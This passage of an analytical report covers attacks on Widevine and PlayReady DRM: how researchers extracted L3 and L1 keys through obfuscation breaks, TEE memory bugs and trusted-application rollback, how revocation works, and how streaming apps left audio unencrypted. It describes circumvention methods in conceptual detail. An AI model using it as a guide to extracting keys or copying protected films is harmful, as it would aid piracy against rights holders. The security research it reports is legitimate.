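*Revisiting Widevine L3* (Custodio Romero, 2025), presented at the hack.lu security conference in October 2025, examined an old Android version of the software. Custodio Romero got the idea of using differential fault analysis from Buchanan's tweet and used it to break the root of trust. He then worked out enough of the obfuscated code to create his own keyboxes. The library he attacked dated from April 2018, and its cryptography has since changed, so his result is strong evidence about old devices but weak evidence about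 new ones.

In his account for Neodyme, Custodio Romero saw no real way for Google to fix the problem. Blocking one of his keyboxes would achieve nothing, because he could make another. To stop him, Google would have to revoke every manufacturer's key that used the old version, and people with older devices would lose access to protected films. He argued that his publication had no practical effect, since some websites already supply decryption keys for L3 films. He had an interest in saying so, having just published an attack, but the availability of those keys suggests that others had managed the same thing before him.

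### One key for everyone, or one for each device

A shared key suits a browser because everyone downloads the same program, and there is no manufacturing step at which to put a different secret into each copy. It also doesn't identify individual users, so it avoids some of the tracking that Patat and colleagues objected to on phones.

If 100 million browsers share one key and it leaks, the license server cannot distinguish the attacker's requests from anyone else's by the key, and refusing that key cuts off every browser until it updates. If each browser had its own key, the server could refuse only the leaked one. Other people can use a stolen device key just as easily as a stolen shared key, but a service might notice one phone appearing to request films from a thousand homes.

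Custodio Romero's result shows that a system can give each device its own key and still lose most of the benefit. The old L3 software created each phone's keybox on the phone itself, using a manufacturer's secret that was the same on many phones. Anyone who recovered that secret could create keyboxes for phones that did not exist. Separate keys therefore limit the damage only if the device does not also contain the means of making more keys. An L1 keybox that a manufacturer installs at the factory is safer in this respect, because extracting it reveals only one phone's secret.

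The ability to update can matter more than how devices share their keys. Google could retire Chrome's shared key because Chrome installs its own updates. Old Android phones had separate keyboxes, but revoking them was still impractical because many of those phones would never receive a replacement for the flawed software.

### Section 1201 and the takedown of 2020

Google also used the law against Hadad's extension. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans circumventing DRM, separately from the ordinary rule against copying. TechNadu's *DRM-Free OnlyFans Downloads Lead to Widevine Project Removal from GitHub* explains that such laws also cover creating and distributing circumvention tools. A programmer can therefore break the law by distributing such a tool, even without ever copying a film.

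Companies have also used the act against security researchers, as Hewlett-Packard did against a group called Snosoft in 2002. In October 2018 the Library of Congress granted a wider research exemption, which Patat and colleagues took to mean that researchers acting in good faith could now, at least in theory, investigate DRM and publish the flaws they found.

The exemption covers circumvention but not the distribution of tools, which affects what researchers publish. Patat and colleagues released software that reproduces Widevine's key ladder but left out the root keys for ethical and legal reasons, so nobody can use it to copy films. Hadad's extension included the key and worked as soon as someone installed it.

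In November 2020 Google asked GitHub, the site where programmers share code, to remove dozens of copies of the extension, and GitHub complied. Online hosts have a strong reason to honor such requests. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* explains that the DMCA protects hosts from liability for their users' copyright infringements if they follow its notice-and-takedown rules.

Writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, Kühn (2020) criticized Google's takedown notice in *A Modest Proposal In The New Age of DMCA Takedown Aggression*. He compared it to the film industry's pursuit of DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs, about 20 years earlier, but thought Google had less at stake because L3 video was of such low quality. Google had also claimed copyright in some of the project's files. Kühn suspected that this claim referred to the keys themselves, and he rejected the idea that a key could be copyrighted.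 He proposed that companies give free-software projects 30 days' warning before sending such notices.

The record industry had recently made a section 1201 complaint about youtube-dl, a program that downloads videos from YouTube. The digital rights group EFF (2020) argued in a letter to GitHub that youtube-dl contains no password or key and only follows the instructions YouTube sends to every visitor's browser. That defense would not have helped Hadad, because his extension depended on a secret that Google had worked hard to hide.

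Takedowns made the extension harder to find, but people still knew how it worked, and Hadad published a full explanation after Google's patch. Rights holders have had to keep sending notices. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Takes Down Widevine Dump Forks Following MPA Complaint* (2022) describes film studios getting GitHub to remove scripts for downloading HD video, most of which were already circulating elsewhere, often in private groups. The owner of OnlyFans, a subscription video site, sent a similar notice about other Widevine tools in April 2025.

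Weak encryption can still be valuable for this reason. If a service sent unencrypted films to browsers, it could complain about illegal copies but would have much less basis to complain about the tools used to make them. Even after people had broken L3, it gave Google something for section 1201 to protect.

### What L3 achieved

L3, Widevine's software tier, did not keep films off pirate sites. TorrentFreak's *DRM-Free OnlyFans Downloads See Widevine Project Nuked From GitHub* says that Widevine-protected content ends up there "almost without exception". The claim covers all of Widevine, and pirates can get films without going through L3, but it still makes it hard to argue that L3 kept any content scarce.

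The resolution cap did more to limit the loss. In 2019 Threatpost described L3 as used mainly for video at 720p and below. A 720p picture has one ninth as many pixels as a 4K one, so even an attacker who completely defeated L3 got a clearly inferior copy. Custodio Romero agreed that an L3 keybox is not enough for pirating the latest series in high quality. The cap also restricted honest customers. Android Police recalled that owners of the OnePlus 5T, which originally supported only L3, could not watch Netflix in 1080p.

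The resolution cap varies by service. According to a 2026 list by Fora Soft, a company that builds streaming software, Disney+ stops at 720p in desktop browsers, while Netflix allows up to 1080p in Chrome and Firefox on macOS and Linux. A 1080p copy has a quarter of the pixels of a 4K one but is good enough for many viewers, so Netflix is relying less on the cap than Disney is, possibly because 1080p copies leak in other ways anyway. Fora Soft believes that most HD piracy comes from recording the output of hardware players or from keys taken from cheap L1 devices, but it gives no measurements.

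L3 probably also deterred casual copying. Most subscribers would not know how to save a film from Chrome, and would have to find a tool that still worked. Hadad's extension made this fairly easy for about seven months before it stopped working. Nobody seems to have measured how many people copied films through L3, or how many more would have done so without it.

The clearest benefit of the software tier was that services could keep customers with laptops and old phones while risking only the versions of films they chose to send. An AI developer that gave such devices a smaller model should expect somebody to extract it, and should ship it only if the business could survive the model's publication. Google could respond to each break with a new key because services kept adding films that the old key would not open, but a new key cannot protect model weights that somebody has already copied.

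## Attacks that reached keys inside the secure hardware

Researchers publicly recovered L1 root keys from a Google phone in 2021 and a Xiaomi phone in 2025. L1 keeps its keys in the TEE, which should protect them from the attacks that broke L3. But the researchers found mistakes in the software running inside the TEE, so they did not have to defeat the hardware that isolates it.

### The Pixel 4 keybox

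Qi Zhao, a researcher at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, recovered the L1 keybox from a Pixel 4 XL, a Google phone that uses Qualcomm's TEE. He presented the attack at the Black Hat Asia conference in May 2021 under the title *Wideshears*.

The flaw was in the part of Widevine's trusted application that decrypts films. Android passes this application a block of encrypted data, with a description of where each piece begins and how long it is. The application should have checked that each piece ended within the block. It checked the piece's length but not its starting position, so a false starting position could make it copy data to or from memory outside the block. Zhao guessed that the developers missed this because the data and its description arrive separately, which makes it hard to keep track of what belongs together.

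The TEE loads each application at a random address to make such mistakes harder to exploit, but there were only about 8,700 possible addresses, so an attacker could keep trying until one worked. Encrypting the stored keybox did not help either, because Widevine's application is allowed to get the decrypted keybox from the TEE, and Zhao used that access.

Zhao took ten minutes to trigger the flaw after finding it, but days to learn how to trigger it at will. Nobody can debug Qualcomm's TEE on a retail phone, so he often had only an error code to work from. He knew of few successful public attacks on this TEE since another researcher's work in 2015 and 2016. An attacker must first have considerable control over Android. That is a serious obstacle for a thief, but not for an owner willing to unlock the phone.

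Zhao did not decrypt a protected film. He tested with *Tears of Steel*, which anyone may copy, partly because he worried about the legal risk of using Netflix or HBO. In *WideLeak*, Patat, Sabt and Fouque point out that he did not show how to get from the keybox to a film. They wrote code for the remaining steps and say it works for both L1 and L3, but they used it only on L3. Together, the two projects cover every step from an L1 phone to a copied film, but neither carried out all of them.

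### Why the isolation did not help

Qualcomm's TEE is built on TrustZone, a design from the chip company Arm in which the processor is always in either a secure or a non-secure state. Android runs in the non-secure state and cannot access secure memory. Trusted applications run in the secure state and can access both secure and non-secure memory. The hardware enforces this boundary reliably, but it cannot check whether a trusted application behaves as its developers intended.

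Widevine's application has to accept data from Android, because the encrypted film arrives that way. If a bug lets that data control which memory the application reads, the hardware will allow the read, because the application has permission to access that memory. An attacker who controls Android can then get secrets out of the TEE without reading secure memory directly.

Mistakes of this kind are common. *Spill the TeA* (Busch, Mao and Payer, 2024) reports that developers write the trusted applications for all the major TEEs in C or C++, which do not stop a program from accessing memory it shouldn't. Patat and colleagues counted 25 public records of security flaws in Widevine implementations between 2014 and 2022, though not all would have exposed a key.

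Keysight's *Breaking TEE Security Part 1* (2021) explains that a TEE should isolate trusted applications from each other and from its kernel, the central program that controls the rest. A flaw in the fingerprint application, for example, should not expose Widevine's keys. Isolation could not have stopped Zhao, because the flawed application was the one allowed to read the keybox.

At least on the phones that Patat and colleagues examined, the L1 application was also easier to study than the L3 code because it was not obfuscated. Obfuscation would not have fixed a missing check, but it might have delayed its discovery. Anyone can copy the program from a phone's published firmware and look for mistakes in it for as long as they like, although leaving the code readable makes sense if the hardware is there to protect only the keys.

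### Why a patch may not be enough

Fixing a flaw like this takes a new version of the trusted application. On most Android phones, trusted applications are signed files in ordinary storage, which Android passes to the TEE as needed. The TEE checks the signature, which proves who made the application but not that it is the latest version. An owner who has kept the old version can therefore put it back after the update and restore the flaw.

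The standard defense against this rollback attack is a counter. Each application has a version number, v, inside the part of the file that the signature covers. The TEE keeps the highest number it has accepted so far, c, in storage that Android cannot alter, and applies three rules:

- if v < c, reject the application
- if v = c, run it
- if v > c, run it and set c to v.

This works only if the manufacturer increases v when it fixes a flaw. If the fixed version has the same number as the flawed one, the TEE will run either.

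Busch and colleagues collected 1,330 firmware images for 51 phone models from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Transsion, which together sell more than 65% of Android phones. The images contained 35,541 copies of trusted applications, 293 of them distinct. The researchers searched these copies for 37 publicly known vulnerabilities and checked whether the manufacturer had raised the version number after fixing each one.

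| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Copies of trusted applications with a known vulnerability | 2,582 |
| Times a manufacturer raised an application's version number | 190 |
| Times this blocked a version with a known vulnerability | 22 |
| Vulnerable applications that the newest firmware would still load | 265 |
| Phone models with at least one of these | 29 of 51 |

The figure of 29 is probably too low because it reflects only published flaws. It excludes Xiaomi's Qualcomm phones, for example, because the researchers knew of no public flaws in their applications. But Xiaomi had never raised a version number on those phones, and the one the researchers tested loaded every old application they tried.

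They also tested three phones for which they did have known flaws. They loaded 21 outdated applications and made 15 of them crash. A crash shows that the flaw is still there, but not that an attacker could use it to steal anything. On two of the phones, they also took control of a trusted application, though not Widevine's.

Widevine's application was among those that crashed. Samsung had fixed a critical flaw in it in 2020 on both the Galaxy A10 and the more expensive Galaxy S10, but raised the version number only on the A10, so the researchers could still load the flawed version on a fully updated S10 in 2023. They point out that raising the number on one phone can put others at greater risk, because attackers can infer that the previous version had a serious flaw, and phones from the same manufacturer often share the code.

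Some manufacturers have dealt with the problem. Samsung now raises the numbers regularly on its newer phones, but told the researchers that it could not do this for the older phones they had reported. From the Pixel 6 onwards, Google has shipped trusted applications only as part of the phone's signed firmware, so an owner cannot swap in an old one separately. But other companies can no longer add their own trusted applications, so an AI developer could not add one to protect its model.

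### A Widevine key exposed by another company's program

In December 2025 the same researchers, appearing as Philipp, 0ddc0de and gannimo, showed how rollback could expose a Widevine key. Their Chaos Communication Congress talk, *A Fiasco in Android TEEs*, described an attack on the Xiaomi Redmi Note 11S, a 2022 phone with a MediaTek chip and a TEE called Beanpod.

The researchers started with a trusted application that MediaTek supplies for installing keys. They had already reported a flaw in it, CVE-2023-32835, in which the program could treat an ordinary number from Android as a memory address and write data there. MediaTek had promptly fixed the flaw, but Beanpod's applications have no version counter, so the phone still accepted the old program and the researchers took control of it.

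Beanpod's permissions were far too broad, so the attack also reached Widevine's keys, which belong to a different application and should have been out of reach. According to *Not To Be Trusted*, the researchers' written account of the talk, the key-installation program could use a memory service that gave it access to all of the phone's memory, including that of other trusted applications. The researchers found Widevine's L1 device key there and copied it. They write that the key would let them imitate the phone's DRM on another machine and save 4K streams, but they did not demonstrate this.

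The researchers got the key through a MediaTek program, an old signature and a badly configured TEE, without needing a flaw in Google's own Widevine application. Busch and colleagues found 187 different trusted applications across Samsung's phones and 106 across Xiaomi's. An AI company that kept its model weights in a phone's TEE could face the same risk from other applications there, most of which it would not have written and could not patch.

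The researchers first had to unlock the phone, which meant registering with Xiaomi and waiting a week. Unlocking evidently did not erase the L1 key. They list more recent phones that use Beanpod, including the Redmi 15C from September 2025, though Xiaomi is replacing Beanpod with its own TEE. The same attack may work on those phones, but in the talk they present the full attack only on the Note 11S.

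### Revoking a stolen key

Each phone has its own keybox, so if a keybox is stolen, Google can revoke that phone alone. According to notices relayed by Axinom, Google revokes individual devices every day and, since 2023, has revoked or downgraded whole series of devices on the fourth Tuesday of each month.

License servers identify compromised device models using Google's Device Certificate Status List, which marks each model's certificate as "OK" or "revoked". If a model is missing from the list, the server treats it as unknown and by default refuses it a license. Companies that run their own servers have to keep their copy of the list up to date. Axinom warns that a server with an old copy will keep serving devices that Google has since found to be vulnerable.

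Widevine's trusted application also has a security patch level, which was 2 on the Nexus 5X that Patat and colleagues examined. Zhao's list of the commands Android sends before playback includes requests for this number and for whether the phone has rollback protection. This information could help a server refuse phones with outdated software. It would be little use against someone who had already extracted the phone's keys, who could write a program that reported any patch level. It also might not have revealed the attack on the Redmi, where the outdated program was MediaTek's, not Widevine's.

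A service can override some revocations. In 2022 the DRM provider PallyCon, now called DoveRunner, told its customers that Google was revoking Android devices that had known vulnerabilities and could no longer receive updates. PallyCon had been overriding these revocations to prevent a sudden loss of service, but from 24 May it would enforce them unless a customer asked otherwise. DoveRunner's *ErrorCode 7110 7115 7116 Widevine device or browser revocation errors* distinguishes revocations that a service can override from permanent ones that it can't. Overriding lets a service keep customers who have old phones. In one test, described in the next section, seven of ten streaming apps still served a phone that Google had revoked.

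For desktop browsers, Google revokes whole versions of the CDM, and the 2024 replacement described earlier was one of several. Axinom's notices give the following schedules:

| New CDM in Chrome's stable release | Earlier CDMs revoked | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2022 | 6 December 2022 | 42 |
| 14 August 2024 | 31 October 2024 | 78 |
| 4 February 2025 | 30 April 2025 | 85 |
| 28 October 2025 | 20 January 2026 | 84 |

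Google made each replacement in response to security issues, which Axinom does not describe. The old CDM was exposed for longer than the table suggests, because somebody had to find the problem and Google had to write a new version before the first date. Even with automatic updates, Google has recently allowed almost three months to retire a version it knows to be vulnerable. In 2024 a service that wanted to keep customers on Windows 7 or 8 had to override the revocation and accept the risk, because the new CDM did not run on those systems.

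Revocation has no effect on films that attackers have already decrypted or content keys they have already extracted. Patat and colleagues found in *WideLeak* that services give all subscribers the same keys for a given film, so a leaked content key works until the service re-encrypts the film with a new one.

### How often L1 keys leak

Pirates probably extract L1 keys, but there is little public evidence of it. Most of the evidence is 4K copies that appear to come from decrypting the original stream. Recording the screen or video output loses some detail, so a copy identical to the service's own file suggests that the pirate had either the key or access to the decrypted stream before it reached the decoder.

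One such copy was the third season of *Stranger Things*, which a pirate group released in 4K in 2019. Toulas, in *‘Stranger Things’ Leak Indicates a Netflix 4K DRM Breach*, concluded from the quality that someone must have broken Netflix's 4K protection. Netflix had not responded to TorrentFreak, which first reported the release. According to The FPS Review's *Pirates Appear to Have Cracked Netflix’s 4K DRM (Again)*, a few untouched 4K copies had also appeared in 2017, before Widevine issued an update. If that update stopped them, pirates may have needed up to two years to find another way in. Neither case shows whether the pirates had a phone's keybox, a key from another device or a different method.

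The Slovenian technology site Računalniške novice claims that most modern copies taken directly from streaming services depend on keys stolen from particular Android devices. It says that Google and Netflix revoke a key when they notice it being used for mass piracy. This fits Google's practice of revoking individual devices every day, which would make little sense if keys hardly ever leaked. However, the site gives no evidence that can be checked, and Google does not appear to publish how many devices it revokes or why. The evidence for PlayReady is better. When certificates for its hardware tier leaked in 2025, Microsoft confirmed in a takedown notice that they were real, according to Red Hot Cyber.

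As of 2026, there does not seem to be any systematic public record of how soon 4K copies appear after a film's release, or of whether the delay has changed over the years. Such a record would help, but it would not settle how often L1 fails, since 4K copies can come from other sources, including other DRM systems and discs.

### Effort and yield compared with L3

The published attacks on L1 took more work than most of those on L3, and each recovered the key of a single phone.

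| Attack | What it recovered | Devices that used the key | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadad, Chrome, 2020 | L3 RSA key pair | Every Windows installation of Chrome | Whatever the service sent to L3 |
| Patat and colleagues, Nexus 5, 2021 | L3 keybox | One phone | 960 × 540, from real services |
| Zhao, Pixel 4 XL, 2021 | L1 keybox | One phone | Potentially HD, but he decrypted no protected film |
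| Philipp and colleagues, Redmi Note 11S, 2025 | L1 device key | One phone | Potentially 4K, by their own account |

Buchanan said that he broke L3 in a few evenings. No total hours are reported for either L1 attack, but both required detailed knowledge of a particular TEE, and the attack on the Redmi combined three weaknesses. Attackers can also target L3 without using its root key. In *Narrowbeer*, Roudot and Sabt studied the effects of tampering with the randomness and the clock that Widevine relies on in desktop browsers, and developed a practical replay attack, in which the software accepts an old message as new.

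Pirates who want the best copy could gain much more from breaking L1, because a 4K picture has 16 times as many pixels as the 960 × 540 video that Patat and colleagues recovered.

An attack on L1 can also be reused, even though each key belongs to one phone, because anyone who has worked out how to attack a phone model can buy another phone of that model and repeat the attack. Suppose a used phone costs $100 and pirates can copy 200 films with its key before Google revokes it. The phones then cost them 50 cents per film. If Google revoked the key twice as quickly, the cost would rise to a dollar per film, which would still be too little to deter serious pirates.

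Revoking phones one at a time therefore works best against people who rely on a key someone else extracted and cannot repeat the attack themselves. To stop a group that can extract more keys, Google would have to fix the flaw, or revoke or downgrade the whole phone model, which would also affect honest owners. On a phone like the Redmi, where the TEE accepts old versions of its own software, an attacker may be able to undo a fix by loading an older version.

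## How ten streaming apps used Widevine in practice

Google can revoke a phone and advise streaming companies on how to encrypt a film, but each company decides how far to follow that advice. In *WideLeak*, a paper presented in June 2022, Patat and colleagues tested what ten companies did.

They asked four questions about each app:

- Does it rely on Widevine?
- Does it encrypt the video, the audio and the subtitles?
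- Does it use different keys for different parts of a film?
- Does it still play on a phone that no longer gets security updates?

Apps download a film's video, audio and subtitles as separate files. If a viewer changes language halfway through, the app keeps the same video and fetches a new audio or subtitle file. Each file can have its own protection or none, so an app may protect the video but not the audio or subtitles.

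The researchers chose the apps using Widevine's customer list and popularity on Google Play. They couldn't add more because some services accept only subscribers with a bank account in a particular country. The results therefore describe large, well-funded services and may not hold for smaller ones.

The researchers monitored the Widevine component on the phone, which runs outside the apps and which the apps have to call. This showed whether an app was using L1 or L3. Taking the ten apps apart would have been slow, because their code is closed and most of them are protected against inspection. The researchers also found the addresses of each app's files, downloaded the files and tried to open them in an ordinary media player. A file that played was not encrypted, so this evidence is hard to dispute. The evidence on keys is less direct. The researchers compared the key identifiers that accompany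 each film, because nobody can tell from an encrypted file which key it needs.

### What the apps encrypted

All ten apps used Widevine and encrypted their video. L1 was widely used, although Chau and colleagues had predicted otherwise in 2018. The apps differed in how they treated everything other than video.

| App | Installs, at least | Audio | Subtitles | Key for the audio | On the 2013 phone |
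|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 1 billion | In clear | In clear | None | Played |
| Disney+ | 100 million | Encrypted | In clear | Same as video | Refused |
| Amazon Prime Video | 100 million | Encrypted | In clear | Separate | Played, with its own DRM |
| Hulu | 50 million | Encrypted | Unknown | Unknown | Played |
| HBO Max | 10 million | Encrypted | In clear | Unknown | Refused |
| Starz | 10 million | Encrypted | Unknown | Same as video | Refused |
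| myCanal | 10 million | In clear | In clear | None | Played |
| Showtime | 5 million | Encrypted | In clear | Same as video | Played |
| OCS | 1 million | Encrypted | In clear | Same as video | Played |
| Salto | 1 million | In clear | In clear | None | Played |

Netflix, myCanal and Salto sent their audio without encryption. Anyone with the address of an audio file could play it without an account, whatever its language.

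Netflix did not know this until the researchers told it. It had used Widevine's function for encrypting arbitrary data to hide the addresses of its files, and believed this was enough. But that function returns its results to the app without any particular protection, so the researchers could read the addresses there. An AI developer could make the same mistake by encrypting the link to a model, or the connection used to download it, while leaving the weights file unencrypted.

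The subtitles were unencrypted on all eight services where the researchers could check them. The researchers suggest that the companies may not think subtitles are worth protecting, and point out that Android has no function for playing encrypted ones.

Google and W3C advise services to give audio its own key, but only Amazon did so consistently. Disney+, Starz, Showtime and OCS used the same key for audio and for video at a given resolution. The researchers couldn't determine what Hulu and HBO Max did because of regional restrictions. A separate audio key is most useful on a device that protects audio less well than video, because someone who recovers the audio key there can't use it to decrypt the video. It does little against an attacker who can open the whole license, which contains both keys.

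Patat and colleagues partly blame Google for publishing so little documentation on Widevine. The results still surprised them, because Google recommends a ready-made Android player that comes with a demonstration of good practice.

### The same keys for every subscriber

Each service gave all its subscribers the same keys for a given title. Giving each subscriber a different key would be very expensive, because the service would need a separate encrypted copy of the title for each one. For a 4-gigabyte film and 10 million subscribers, those copies would take up 40 million gigabytes.

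A shared key is only 16 bytes long, so a pirate can easily send other people the key instead of the film. Every subscriber's device received the same key, so no one can tell from the key whose device it came from.

### The test on a 2013 phone

To answer the question about outdated devices, the researchers used the Nexus 5, whose last official update was Android 6.0.1. It supported only L3 and ran version 3.1.0 of Widevine's CDM, when the current version was 15.0.

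All ten apps installed, but Disney+, HBO Max and Starz refused to provision the phone, which the researchers took to mean that Google had revoked it. The other seven apps played films in less than high definition. Six of them relied on the phone's own Widevine software, while Amazon's app used its own built-in DRM library, as it does on any phone that has only L3.

The researchers had already recovered this phone's keybox through the flaw later listed as CVE-2021-0639. With the keybox, they worked down the key ladder to the content keys and decrypted films from Netflix, Hulu, myCanal, Showtime, OCS and Salto, which they could then play on a PC without an account. They did not do this with Amazon, probably because its library did not depend on the keybox they had. Neither blocking screen recording nor SafetyNet, Google's check for tampered phones, would have stopped them, because both protect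 the app and the attack did not touch it.

The three refusals are good evidence that revocation works when a service applies it. The phone's root of trust was just as exposed with Disney+ as with Netflix, but Disney+ never sent the phone a key.

### Reach against revocation

When every device receives the same key to a film, an attacker can choose the easiest device to attack. Let c(d) be the effort of extracting a key from device d, and let D(v) be the set of devices that receive the key to version v of the film. The effort of obtaining that version is then

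C(v) = the smallest c(d) among all devices d in D(v).

Adding a device to the set can lower C(v) but never raise it. Suppose extracting a key takes two days on an old phone, 20 days on a current L3 phone and 200 days on an L1 phone. If a service sends the standard-definition version of a film to all three, an attacker can obtain it with two days of work, even if nearly all subscribers own the L1 phone. If the service drops the old phone and supports no other device as weak, the work rises to 20 days. But if another service offers the film and still supports the old phone, an attacker can get the film in two days.

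It is easier to see what a service would lose by refusing revoked phones. Suppose 1% of its 10 million subscribers watch only on those phones and pay $10 a month. Refusing the phones could lose the service $12 million a year and some goodwill, because they would otherwise have kept working. In return, the service would make it harder to copy low-resolution versions of its videos, which pirates can often get in other ways.

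*Bust the Trust*, Patat's doctoral thesis (2023), adds that the people who could keep a phone secure have little reason to do so for a film company's benefit. Subscribers care less than streaming services do about updating DRM software, and the services depend on phone updates to deliver security patches. When the study appeared, even Google had promised only three years of updates for most of its Pixel phones.

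Patat and colleagues concluded that services should follow Google's revocations strictly, because "deprecated phones create more risks than benefits". Their experiment demonstrates the risk but not that it outweighs the benefits, because they did not count the customers who use such phones or estimate what the leaked copies cost. A service that has made this comparison might reasonably decide to keep those customers and accept the loss of its low-resolution films. Netflix was surprised by the finding about its audio, which suggests that services do not always know what they are exposing.

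The same formula applies when a developer decides which phones may download a model. If every phone receives identical weights, supporting one more poorly protected phone weakens the model's protection on all the others.

### How separate keys limited the damage

The highest resolution the researchers recovered was 960 × 540, a quarter of the pixels of 1080p. All the services they could examine encrypted each resolution with a different key, and none sent the Nexus 5 the keys for high definition.

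In the formula, each resolution has its own set of devices and therefore its own weakest device. With the figures above, a high-definition version sent only to L1 phones still takes 200 days to obtain, even though the standard-definition version takes two days.

This works only if the license server withholds the high-definition keys from weak devices, and Patat and colleagues were not sure how strictly services did so. A public project had already obtained 1080p video from Netflix in browsers limited to L3 by changing what the browser requested, and the researchers inferred that there was no strong check on browsers. They suggested trying this on Android, where it might yield high-definition keys without attacking L1, but they had not done so.

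Another explanation is that Netflix was willing to let L3 browsers have 1080p but its player did not request it. Netflix now offers 1080p in some desktop browsers, as the section on L3 reported, so it may not have considered this a serious breach. In either case, an attacker can get only the keys that the server will send, but these may include keys that the service's own player does not request.

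### What Netflix and Google did

The researchers reported their findings to the companies before publishing. Netflix responded quickly and paid them through its bug bounty program, which rewards people who report security flaws.

Google's patch for the keybox flaw did not reach phones like the Nexus 5, and the researchers saw no clear way to upgrade them. Google could not make the services stop sending keys to such phones. The paper does not report whether Netflix started encrypting its audio, or whether any of the seven services stopped supporting the Nexus 5.

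### Later tests

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the ten-app test on phones. Patat's December 2023 thesis contains the same table of results. The phone figures are therefore about five years old, and some of the services may have changed their practice. Researchers have since tested several of the same services on PCs, where the pattern looks similar.

Roudot and Sabt showed that their 2025 replay attack worked against real streaming services by playing one license repeatedly on different computers. A subscriber could create a license that never expired, and someone without a subscription could then use it. They reported the flaw to Widevine and state that newer versions of the CDM fix it. Revocation would do little about licenses people had already saved, because it takes effect when a player contacts the license server, and a replayed license makes that contact unnecessary.

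In June 2026, Ruytenberg, Karvandi and colleagues at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam reported in *Now Playing in Plaintext* that they had recovered audio from Netflix, Amazon Prime Video, HBO Max, Spotify and others on a PC. They list hardware protection for Netflix, and only L3 for Prime Video, HBO Max and Spotify's standard service. For Netflix in Chrome they list Widevine L1, although TPStreams describes desktop browsers as limited to L3. They did not need a flaw in any DRM system, because the sound has to leave the protected hardware decrypted to reach the speakers.

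Encrypting the audio, which Netflix failed to do on phones, would stop strangers from downloading it but not a determined subscriber from copying it. Ruytenberg and colleagues describe Netflix's audio on PCs as protected by DRM. Netflix may have corrected its mistake, or it may always have treated PCs differently from phones. The team disclosed the weakness in September 2025 and was still waiting for the vendors' response nine months later. The possible fixes would drive away customers, because sending sound only over encrypted connections would rule out most speakers and headphones, and extending the protection into the audio hardware would make all existing audio devices obsolete.

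Two months later, Roudot and Sabt showed in *Defective by Design* that desktop browsers expose the video too. In these browsers, Widevine's CDM returns audio decrypted but still compressed, so an attacker who intercepts it at that point gets an exact copy. In a common configuration, the CDM returns video in the same form. Otherwise it returns decoded frames, which Roudot and Sabt could compress again with negligible loss of quality. They say the attack works on any Widevine-protected content on Windows and Linux, and they tried it on premium services. Livshits and Mikityuk had copied films at the same point in Chrome ten years earlier.

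Services could avoid this weakness by requiring hardware protection on PCs, but they would lose customers. According to heise online's *Researcher extracts DRM key from Microsoft and downloads Netflix movies*, a researcher who tested Prime Video, Canal+, HBO Max, Netflix and SkyShowtime on Windows found that none of them required it. HBO Max had refused the Nexus 5, a revoked phone, in the phone study, but in the Amsterdam team's test it sent films to PCs using L3, which protects them entirely in software.

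## PlayReady on Windows PCs

On Windows PCs, the Edge browser uses Microsoft's PlayReady, while Chrome has mostly relied on Widevine. PlayReady also runs on the Xbox, televisions and set-top boxes. A weakness on one of these devices can affect the others, because a license server may accept all of them.

### Three security levels

Microsoft's *Security Level* defines three levels for clients, which are the devices and programs that play protected content. The client's certificate states its level.

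| Level | Purpose | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| SL150 | Development and testing | Nothing, so keys and films may be completely unprotected |
| SL2000 | Commercial content, on devices or in apps | Protect keys and content by software or hardware |
| SL3000 | The best commercial content, on devices only | Protect keys and content in a TEE, use PlayReady 3.0 or later, and meet extra rules |

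SL2000 roughly corresponds to Widevine's L3 and SL3000 to L1, but services usually send better video to SL2000 devices than to L3 devices. According to Fora Soft, the standard Hollywood agreements allow high definition on SL2000 and reserve 4K for SL3000, which Microsoft introduced in 2015. Someone who breaks SL2000 may therefore get a film in 1080p, while many services have sent L3 devices only 720p or less.

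The security level is a promise by the client's maker. Microsoft says that the higher the level, "the more robust the client has claimed to be". SL3000 requires a documented security review of the component that contains PlayReady, but Microsoft lets the component's maker do the review itself instead of hiring an outside laboratory.

A service can enforce the levels in two places. The license server can read the client's level from its certificate and withhold the keys for 4K. Each license also states a minimum level, and a client below that level should not play the film. The server's check is much stronger, because someone who has extracted a client's private keys can open its licenses with a program that ignores the minimum.

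### The Protected Media Path

On a PC without hardware protection, Windows relies on the Protected Media Path, which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista. The browser or other player sends commands such as play and pause to a separate process, which decrypts and decodes the film, so the player never handles the decrypted film. Windows isolates this process so that other programs should not be able to read its memory. The process accepts only signed components that Microsoft has approved. Other companies can supply decoders, but a pirate should not be able to add a component that saves the film.

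The isolation depends on the Windows kernel, which can read the memory of every process. Drivers for graphics cards and other hardware run inside the kernel, so someone could write a driver that copies the film. Windows therefore monitors the software loaded into the kernel and stops playing protected films if it finds any it cannot verify. It can also encrypt the video on its way to the graphics card and require HDCP on the cable to the screen.

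Microsoft uses a compiler technology called Warbird to make PlayReady's code on Windows hard to study. Warbird obfuscates programs and can encrypt parts of them. White-box cryptography hides the keys.

But all these defenses are software, so a PC owner who can change the kernel can also change the code in it that checks for tampering. In January 2007 the developer Alex Ionescu announced that he had found a way around the Protected Media Path. He released no code, for fear of a lawsuit under the DMCA. Microsoft said two months later that his method would not work, and outsiders could not tell who was right.

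### The set-top boxes

Adam Gowdiak, whose tests on Windows ended the previous section, founded the Polish company AG Security Research. He began his work on PlayReady with the set-top boxes of Canal+, a pay-television company. In December 2022 he announced in *Microsoft PlayReady security research* (2022), published by his research lab, Security Explorations, that he had used a fake device identity to gain complete access to the films and content keys in Canal+'s on-demand library in Poland. The library held more than 18,000 films.

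Security Explorations also published an account of Microsoft's replies. Microsoft's security team closed the case that summer because "this is not a server-side compromise". The PlayReady team contacted Gowdiak in October and agreed that the boxes' certificate was compromised. But the team said each streaming company was responsible for checking who could use its license server, and that if a company did this badly, "a client-side secret theft is game over".

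Microsoft did not revoke the certificate immediately, because it saw no sign of large-scale piracy and little pressure from content owners. Gowdiak questioned how Microsoft could know whether large-scale piracy had occurred. The weakness had existed for more than four years, and Canal+ did not watermark its films, so copies could have leaked without anyone tracing them to the boxes.

Canal+ shut down the on-demand service on some of its boxes in 2023, and Microsoft revoked the certificate on 12 August 2024, two years after Gowdiak reported the problem. He says he got his program working again in less than an hour. He gave it an identity from a Windows 10 PC, and the license server for the set-top boxes accepted it.

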